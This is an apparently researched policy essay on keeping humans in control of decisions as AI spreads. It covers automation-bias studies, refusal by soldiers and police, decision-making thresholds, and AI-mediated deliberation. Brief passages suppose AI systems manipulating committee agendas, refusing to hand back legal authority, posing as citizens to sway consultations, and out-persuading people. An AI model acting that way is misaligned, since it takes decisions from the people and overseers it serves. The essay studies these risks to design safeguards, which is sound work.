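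In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. He could overrule the system because he had knowledge that it didn't use. A successor who learned about the world mainly through the same system might lack the knowledge needed to overrule it.

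Other countries can't check whether the US or China keeps its promise. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a 1980s arms treaty, under which inspectors measured the neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical. No comparable measurement could show that a human made a decision.

### Do human reviewers really decide?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the human when something goes wrong.

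Green wrote before chatbots became common, but newer experiments mostly support his view of what people can do. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen job applicants with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, the participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, the participants favoured it too in up to 90% of cases, even though they were free to choose anyone.

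Expertise and training may not be enough either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

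A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of oversight that the AI Act relies on. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

The participants in these studies were making simulated decisions, so nobody lost a job or a loan, and a sample of 44 doctors is small. The researchers also planted many more errors than a good system would make. The results show that reviewers often miss errors, but not how many they miss at work.

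Override rates from real workplaces are even harder to interpret. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise its score, but according to a 2024 investigation by the *New York Times*, they accept it about 95% of the time. The officers might be accepting the scores without much thought, or the scores might usually be right. To find out, somebody would have to count how often officers noticed when the system was wrong.

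### How a reviewer becomes a formality

The simplest reason human review becomes a formality is that reviewers have too many cases. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. An employer can unintentionally cause a milder version of this problem by giving a reviewer 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, including time to read the file.

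The fewer errors an AI makes, the more likely the person approving its recommendations is to miss each one. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Skills can fade as well. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they performed without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in the doctors' workload, may have caused the drop. But if AI was the cause, the doctors lost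 some of the skill they would need to supervise it within a few months. A new doctor who trained with AI from the start might never acquire that skill.

Liability also discourages people from disagreeing with the system. A loan officer who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has made a personal mistake, whereas one who follows a wrong recommendation can point out that the manager bought the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for a machine that they barely controlled.

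Many reviewers also have no independent information. A reviewer who sees only the system's inputs and conclusion can check whether the conclusion follows, but can't tell if the inputs are false. SB 947 allows this kind of review.

All these problems would remain even if employers sincerely wanted good oversight, and their sincerity would make another problem worse. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 99% of the time, a human reviewer does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI will be right about 11 times out of 12. An employer who cared only about accuracy would therefore tell the reviewer to stop overriding the AI.

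Existing laws mostly justify human review as a way to catch errors and unfairness, and that justification weakens as AI improves. Gradual disempowerment is a concern even if the AI is right, so a plan that reserves decisions for humans would need to state that people should make them even when an AI would be more accurate. That is hard to defend for reading X-rays, where patients want the correct answer, but much easier for going to war or deciding who can vote, where the correct answer depends largely on what people want.

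### What makes review work better

In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to keep reviewers engaged. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's, or had to wait for its advice. They followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice immediately with an explanation. But participants disliked the designs that helped most, which suggests that employees and their managers would press to remove them.

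In Wilson and colleagues' study, some participants took a test of their own unconscious associations before they screened applicants. This made them up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. The test's effect is useful, but small compared with that of the biased AI.

Requiring reviewers to correct the AI errors they flag is a sensible idea that can backfire. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions. Participants who also had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting them was less work. Many real jobs create the same incentive, since officials often have to write a justification to override a recommendation but only click a button to accept it. A law could reverse this incentive by requiring a short reason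 for every approval, though reviewers might soon start pasting in the same reason each time.

A better approach is to test reviewers the way airports test baggage screeners. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fictional weapon into the image of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers how many weapons the screeners miss. A regulator could require similar tests for decisions on loans, benefits or dismissals, planting known errors among the cases and publishing the share that reviewers catch. A bank employee who clicks "approve" several thousand times a day would fail such a test within hours. Based on the available evidence, these tests would do more to keep human review from becoming a formality than any definition of "meaningful" involvement.

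Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. Planting errors to see if the human overseers catch them would supply evidence of whether the oversight works.

If a person must decide every case before seeing the AI's answer, the AI saves much less labour, which increases the incentive to evade the rule. A transition plan would probably do better to reserve a few important decisions for humans and pay for serious review of them than to require a human signature on everything.

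### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Human involvement in the armed forces and the police is valuable apart from any effect on accuracy, because people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains a government. It can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

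In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Commanders of elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But a government can survive a few refusals if it can find enough other people who will obey. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the crackdown in June.

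Automation reduces the number of people needed to carry out an order. It also makes refusals more uniform, since a thousand soldiers may each judge an order separately, while a thousand copies of one AI model will probably all reach the same judgement. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, as the AI in charge of the missiles does in Plan A. But whoever controls the training would then control which orders the AI refuses, and could perhaps remove its refusals overnight.

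Surveillance has depended on human labour too. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and a large network of informants to watch around 16 million people. A state using AI could read everyone's messages with a small fraction of that staff. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a state might predict protests and stop them before they began, which would take away revolution as a last resort.

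A law could protect this check in two ways. An authorization rule would require a human to approve each use of force, or each search through an individual's data. This guarantees that somebody has a chance to refuse, but a government could give the job to one loyal officer who approves everything. A staffing rule would require humans to hold the posts that orders pass through, from the commander to the people who operate the weapons. This preserves the number of people who have to cooperate. The two rules work best together, because authorization is a stronger check when the approving officer's colleagues also know about the order and could refuse it.

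### Current rules on weapons and policing

Current law does little to reserve decisions for a human. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike, and the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty.

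Some police forces have stricter rules, usually because of a specific mistake. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter on video. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's police can't arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. They also can't put the matched person in a photo line-up unless they have independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The settlement therefore requires what SB 947 leaves out. An officer who has to find other evidence may well discover that the match is wrong, and also has a reason to think about whether to make the arrest.

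A public dispute over who can refuse began in early 2026. In January, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI. Anthropic, whose models the military was already using, would not drop its restrictions on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

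In a statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and lacked the judgement that professional troops exercise. He also pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful missions to support.

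President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. OpenAI had by then reached its own agreement with the department. The language OpenAI published bars its AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. This restriction is less firm than it sounds, because the department's policy is largely the directive, which calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement.

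The dispute is an example of burden shifting. As AI takes over work that analysts and soldiers used to do, some of the power to refuse moves from them to the company that supplies the AI. A company is poorly suited to hold this power because it can change its terms, a new owner can have different views, and the government can turn to a competitor. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers and police officers are much harder to replace all at once. Congress could instead put limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the government whichever supplier it chose.

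A strict law of this kind would probably need an international agreement to work on the battlefield, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Police and domestic intelligence agencies aren't racing against a foreign rival in the same way. A country could require human officers to authorize and carry out any use of force against its own residents and lose little except money, so the rule passes the lone-country test. A leader who wanted to use force against the public would still have to persuade many people to take part. This would not prevent every abuse, since human soldiers have staged plenty of coups.

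## Minimum human participation in decision-making bodies

Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, but cabinets, councils and company boards decide what to order. AI could gradually take over much of that work too, and these bodies could keep their human members long after those members had stopped deciding anything.

In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American non-profit research organization, proposed a way to measure this change. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that governments consider requiring a minimum human presence in the groups that can settle important questions.

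### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's formal definition, which *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* restates, a group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranks those options the same way, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. Any four are also decisive but not minimal, because they could lose one member and still have a majority.

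Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency: humans can lose their seats, AIs can gain votes, or AIs can choose which options voters see.

### A committee of five

In an example that isn't from Moon and Boudreaux, five people sit on a city's planning committee and decide by majority, so there are 10 minimal coalitions of three people each.

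If the city leaves two seats empty because AI now does most of the preparatory work, any two of the remaining three people can decide. Humans still make every decision, but fewer of them have to agree.

Suppose the city keeps all five people and gives two AI systems a vote each. A majority is now four of seven votes, so there are 35 minimal coalitions, and only five of them are all human. The table also shows what happens if the city requires at least three humans in every decisive coalition.

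| Members of the minimal coalition | Simple majority | At least three humans required |
|---|---|---|
| Four humans | 5 | 5 |
| Three humans and one AI | 20 | 20 |
| Two humans and two AIs | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 25 |

Under a simple majority, two humans can pass a proposal over the objections of the other three if both AIs support it. If both AIs oppose it, it needs four human votes. Two copies of the same model would probably vote together most of the time, so whoever trained that model could often decide whether a proposal needed two human votes or four.

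Requiring three humans means that any three, a majority of the humans, can block a proposal again, but they still can't pass one without a fourth human or an AI. For them to do both, the city would have to let any three humans decide. The AI votes would then never change the result, so the AIs would effectively be advisers.

Finally, an AI might also prepare the agenda. If 40 developers apply to build on a site and the AI puts forward three, it has rejected the other 37 without a vote, but the table stays the same.

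Even an AI that shows the committee every option can have a lot of influence. For example, the original five people might have to choose between a park, a library and housing. Two prefer the park to the library and the library to housing. Two others prefer the library, then housing, then the park. The fifth prefers housing, then the park, then the library. The park therefore beats the library by three votes to two, the library beats housing by four to one, and housing beats the park by three to two. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, provided everyone votes sincerely. An AI that sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result, even though only humans vote.

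In an interview published as RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, since people don't know about the options that AI has excluded. AI may also gain control of agendas before it gains votes, because letting an AI draft an agenda requires no rule change. Giving it a vote usually requires a visible one, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already requires company directors to be human. A participation threshold therefore needs a rule about agendas as well. For instance, human members could have the right to add options without the AI's approval, and staff could check a random sample of the options it left out.

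### The end state

According to Moon and Boudreaux, the erosion of agency has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They want organizations to monitor how close they are to that state.

This resembles Arrow's theorem in social choice theory, which shows that if a finite group ranks three or more options consistently, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how its members rank those two, one member must be a dictator. Majority voting avoids having a dictator because its rankings are sometimes inconsistent, as in the choice between the park, the library and housing. That inconsistency also gives the person or AI setting the agenda so much power.

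A single decisive coalition doesn't by itself show that humans have lost control. A jury of twelve people that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury. Counting coalitions can also hide a drop in the number of humans needed for a decision. Giving two AIs a vote in the planning committee raised the number of minimal coalitions from 10 to 35 and their size from three to four, but two of those four members can be AIs, so two humans can now be enough. The most important measure is probably the smallest number of humans who have to agree.

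### Setting a threshold

Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering thresholds in fields where mistakes could do serious harm, such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The right threshold would depend on what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and for humans to be able to retake control. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include coalition composition in the AI risks it measures.

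The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary from a conservative Christian news site, calls on NIST to set enforceable thresholds. This support is encouraging because it comes from well outside AI safety. But NIST mainly writes voluntary standards, so Congress or a regulator would have to make a threshold binding.

A minimum for human participation works better as a number than as a percentage. If a city's planning committee shrinks from five people to three, it is still 100% human, so it would still meet any percentage requirement. A rule that three humans must agree to each decision would require the smaller committee to be unanimous, which would give the city a reason to fill the empty seats.

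Thresholds do well on the obsolescence test, because people can hold seats on a council even if their labour is worth nothing. A parliament or court could also adopt a threshold without waiting for other countries, although a military command that has to react within seconds could not. Thresholds do less well on the evasion test, because human members could vote as their AI advisers recommended, and the experiments on human reviewers suggest that many would.

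A threshold also does not specify who chooses the humans. A president who replaced 50,000 officials with AI and kept a loyal cabinet of 20 would satisfy any threshold for the cabinet. This is a form of burden shifting, since citizens would depend on those 20 people instead of a large civil service. A plan that sets a threshold for a decision-making body therefore also needs staffing rules for the people who carry out its decisions.

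### Could people take decisions back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* measures agency, or how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses a separate probability for how likely people are to keep meaningful agency or get it back. A country whose people had delegated a great deal but could easily reverse it could have low agency and a high probability of regaining it. Counting human votes addresses only how much agency people have at the time, not how likely they are to keep or regain it.

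Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover. AIs in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, makes a bold claim about skills. The paper describes institutions that chase visible crises, hand more decisions to AI to save time, and lose the ability to challenge it. In Sahoo's model, C is an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations, and it changes each year as follows:

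C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI. U is 1 if its people leave their capacity unused that year, and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 16% left after ten years. Sahoo concludes that institutions will typically pass a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, and that standard remedies, such as registers for contesting decisions, only delay it.

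The equation can't show that the loss is irreversible, because capacity can never grow in it. An institution that stopped delegating completely would keep its remaining capacity but never regain what it had lost. Sahoo checks the result by changing the two rates, but this only changes the date of the collapse. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a package of deeper reforms, although the equation doesn't allow any recovery.

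The evidence for the rates is weak too. Sahoo cites losses of 10–15% a month to support a yearly loss of about the same size, but losing 10% a month compounds to 72% a year. Sahoo supports one claim about fading cognitive skills with a paper called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". The only historical test uses US federal spending on prevention and planning, which Sahoo says fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024. Spending doesn't measure skill, and for most of that period governments couldn't delegate much to AI. Sahoo also says the 2007 figure of $150 billion was about 86% of federal spending, but the government spent roughly $2.7 trillion that year.

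Other work gives better reasons to worry. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may lose some skill within months. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models learning as well as forgetting and still finds a critical threshold, with education, medicine, navigation and aviation as test cases. One of its assumptions is that learning requires some existing capability, which would explain why people might struggle to relearn a skill they had completely lost.

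*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the knowledge that a community shares. People who can rely on accurate AI have less reason to learn, even though their learning adds to what everyone else knows. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but the harm outweighs the benefit if AI agents become very accurate. Shared knowledge also has a tipping point in the model. These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that a real institution has crossed such a tipping point.

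People can sometimes recover a skill they have neglected. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed the training in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. The Navy could still find people who knew how to do it, but an institution that had delegated a task for 40 years might find no one who did.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making and keep the expertise and institutional knowledge they would need to do so. To test this, a benefits agency could switch off its AI for a week each year, have its staff decide real claims, and publish the backlog and the error rate. Hospitals already practise working without their electronic records in case the computers fail.

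A drill shows whether people have the skills to take over, but not whether AIs with legal authority would give up that authority. To keep AIs from holding on to it, a law could make their voting rights expire every two years unless a majority of the human members renewed them.

Sahoo's best proposal, which doesn't depend on the model, is to require human deliberation for some major decisions because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. This is a reason to reserve a decision for humans even when AI would be more accurate.

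### What to measure, and what it could trigger

Most existing AI tests don't measure who makes decisions in institutions. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. It uses language models to simulate users' questions and to grade how well AI assistants support human agency in six respects. But an assistant could do well in individual conversations while a ministry handed it one decision after another. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. He also proposes tracking how often people override AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles.

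To measure influence across society, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become, since complexity may make them harder for people to understand. They would also watch for AI involvement in lobbying.

Few of these measures are ready to use. Statistical offices publish labour's share of GDP but don't report AI separately from other capital. To do so, they would need a rule for dividing the value of a contract that a lawyer and an AI drafted together. Nobody keeps a register of major corporate decisions, and regulators would have to define "major" and "mostly" before they could create one. Researchers can already count the words and cross-references in a law, but laws were getting longer well before AI could write them.

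A metric is more useful if crossing a set level automatically triggers a response. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which draws on 26 tabletop games about AI-driven crises, recommends emergency fiscal tools that lawmakers authorize in advance and that take effect once job losses reach a set level. Lawmakers could also authorize other provisions in advance and tie them to triggers, while citizens still have the leverage to demand them.

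| Measure | Available today? | What it could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest humans needed to pass a decision | Yes, from a body's voting rules | A freeze on new AI votes |
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes | A dividend, or an increase in one |
| AI's share of GDP | No | The same, once statisticians agree on a method |
| Share of major corporate decisions made by AI | No, companies would have to report it | Closer supervision of the company |
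| Complexity of law | Partly, through length and cross-references | A review of whether citizens can understand new laws |
| Override rates and time per decision | Often, in an organization's own records | An inspection, since a low override rate may only mean that the AI is accurate |
| Results of a drill without AI | Not yet, but an agency could start at any time | Hiring and training |

Labour's share of GDP may be a late warning, because wages rise before they collapse in the model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt. Drill results could give an earlier warning, and they are hard to fake if an outside inspector chooses the week of the drill. By contrast, a company could lower its reported share of decisions made by AI by having an employee sign each one.

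Kulveit and colleagues treat the level at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question, so any trigger would be partly a guess. Lawmakers could reasonably make cheap responses, such as more training, easier to trigger than expensive ones, such as a national dividend.

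## AI tools that help citizens deliberate

A participation threshold can keep three humans on a city's planning committee, but it doesn't help other residents, who can vote every few years and perhaps answer a survey. Consulting the public more thoroughly has always been slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026) describes an example from the US system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics thought the system might treat older patients unfairly. Public consultations led to a new formula that doctors and patients praised, but the process took 20 years. Under Plan A, most people would lose their jobs in about half that time.

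AI could make consultation much faster. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) points out that language models can summarize thousands of comments, translate between languages, and help people express views they struggle to put into words. Once such a system is running, adding another participant costs little.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Much of the recent work builds on the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group of about five people might use the machine to discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16.

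1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements that try to express what the five have in common.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
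5. The participants rank these statements themselves, then privately criticize the one that comes top.
6. The machine uses the criticisms to draft new statements. The participants rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. With the simulated election, people don't have to read dozens of drafts, and it strengthened their endorsement of the results more than any other part of the system did.

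The software combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins. If the statements beat one another in a circle, as the park, the library and housing did, the method gives priority to the larger majorities. It also stops nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they could earn a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing opinions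 fairly or including the minority's view.

The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of an issue minus the share on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, a fifth of the difference between those scores. Groups that only read one another's opinions didn't converge. However, groups also seemed to converge when they preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI specifically.

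The Habermas Machine mostly avoided drowning out minorities, which a tool like this could easily do. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, after they had criticized the drafts. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. The participants discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine couldn't check facts. No policy depended on the outcome, and people might behave quite differently if it affected their taxes.

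### Later tests

A later experiment from Google DeepMind was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide donations among charities after five minutes of live text chat. The groups' choices determined how $7,200 in real donations was divided. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. Participants preferred having them, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points.

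This study shows that people can trust a process more while an AI is changing its result. A government that surveyed participants about their satisfaction would have missed the problem. The study differs from the earlier experiment because the facilitators joined a short conversation and didn't simulate an election.

AI summaries of large consultations can also under-represent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that 18 language models did this systematically when tested on 3,000 opinions from Americans about ten public questions. The Habermas Machine may have done better because it predicts each person's reaction and lets people object to the draft, but it has only done better in groups of up to five.

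Tessler and colleagues suggest a way to include more people. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, produce a statement of common ground at each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their objections dropped out. The idea is promising but still needs testing.

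AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI before meeting their group. The distance between the most extreme opinions in these groups shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the control groups. Participants' overall change of opinion was about the same in both conditions, which suggests that the AI didn't push them in a particular direction. However, this is only weak evidence of what would happen if the AI's operator wanted to push them.

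### Is agreement the right goal?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several critics' objections to the aim of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that technical fixes take the politics out of political questions.

If a warehouse company plans to replace 2,000 workers with robots, a mediator might find that everyone agrees the company should "support affected employees through the transition". The workers could sincerely endorse this statement and still lose their jobs on the company's terms. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can also record disagreements, which would help people negotiate or vote on them afterwards. That is a good answer for a town choosing where to put a bus lane, but the warehouse workers need an advocate of their own,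 such as a union or an AI representative that bargains for each of them.

People who use the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls this "a very controlled form of deliberation". Privacy makes it easier to be honest, but people who organize a campaign or a boycott usually have to know and trust each other. A plan that replaced public meetings with private conversations between citizens and a machine could make resistance harder to organize.

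### Taiwan and California

In 2015, long before modern chatbots existed, a network of civic-minded programmers in Taiwan launched vTaiwan, an online process for consulting citizens on new laws. It used Polis, a platform where people post short statements and vote on other people's, but can't reply. The software maps participants by how they vote, which encourages people to write statements that appeal to both sides, as MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* explains.

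One of its first topics was how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. About 3,000 people took part over four weeks, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Within days they had split into two camps, with about twice as many people against Uber as for it. MIT Technology Review reports that both camps then began writing about shared concerns, such as passenger safety and insurance, until seven comments had almost universal approval. These comments helped set the agenda for a public meeting that was broadcast live. The following year, Taiwan introduced a new category of taxi that passengers could book by app, though its dispute with Uber continued.

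Under the vTaiwan process, the government agreed either to act on the points of consensus or to explain, point by point, why it couldn't yet do so. This commitment was political rather than legal, but it was more than most consultations offer. The process was also narrow in scope, as the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says vTaiwan deliberately chose issues with an online component.

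California promised less when it used a new platform, Engaged California, to ask Los Angeles survivors of the January 2025 Eaton and Palisades fires what the recovery should prioritize. More than 8,000 people signed up, according to the governor's count, which was reported in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Newsom calls on fire survivors to help shape rebuilding*. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, the state invited more than 3,000 people to online town halls, and over six months participants produced an action plan that called for immediate community support and long-term infrastructure improvements. Fewer people probably deliberated than signed up or received an invitation.

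The California Office of Data and Innovation says in *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* that the survivors' priorities will "inform and guide" officials. That wording doesn't require officials to do anything or to explain why they haven't. Marino and Weinberg (2026), who helped create the programme, acknowledge that it needs elected officials who are willing to act on what they hear. The programme's topic for 2026 is the economic impact of AI, so Californians can now use it to tell their government what they think about losing their jobs to AI, but they can't require the government to respond.

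### Being heard without having power

Citizens can deliberate well and still have little power over the outcome. In France, 150 randomly chosen citizens spent months in 2019 and 2020 drafting 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals unfiltered to parliament, regulators or a referendum, but he rejected three and the government weakened many others. The citizens had met experts, debated in person and reached agreement, so better software would hardly have changed the outcome.

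Defenders of these tools can reply that information about what citizens want gives citizens influence. A minister has more trouble dismissing a representative group that studied an issue for months than a protest, which can be written off as a noisy minority. A public record of what people want also helps opposition parties, journalists and courts. But this influence depends on politicians needing public support, and they may need it less as AI takes over people's work.

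Consultation could even make things worse, because people who have discussed a decision may feel less need to protest against it, and a government can cite their participation as proof that it listened. Participants in the charity experiment felt more included even though they had no more say.

### Who controls the summary?

An operator can influence almost every step of a consultation by choosing the question, recruiting the participants, writing the model's instructions, and deciding which statements people see. If none of the 16 drafts mentions a tax on robots, nobody can vote for one. An AI could control a planning committee's agenda in the same way, but here the control affects thousands of people who can't easily compare what they were shown.

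The Habermas Machine has some protection against this, because participants rank the statements themselves and can criticize the winner. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements leaned to one side and whether participants moved in that direction, and found no significant relationship. But they were honest researchers looking for accidental bias, whereas an operator who wanted a particular result could test thousands of wordings in private and use the one that worked best.

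Polis is harder to steer in this way because people vote on statements that other people wrote, but its software still has an influence. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the Uber consultation, warns that the algorithm's effects are difficult to separate from those of the platform's design, its users and the issue itself.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI agents changed what groups agreed on simply by taking part as ordinary members. An outsider might not be able to tell the resulting consensus from one that people reached on their own. A company that opposed a tax on AI could flood an open consultation with thousands of AI agents posing as polite, reasonable people.

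### How well AI persuades

AI systems that help people deliberate can also change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The preprint, first released in June 2026, is by researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI.

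In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

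| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's additional effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

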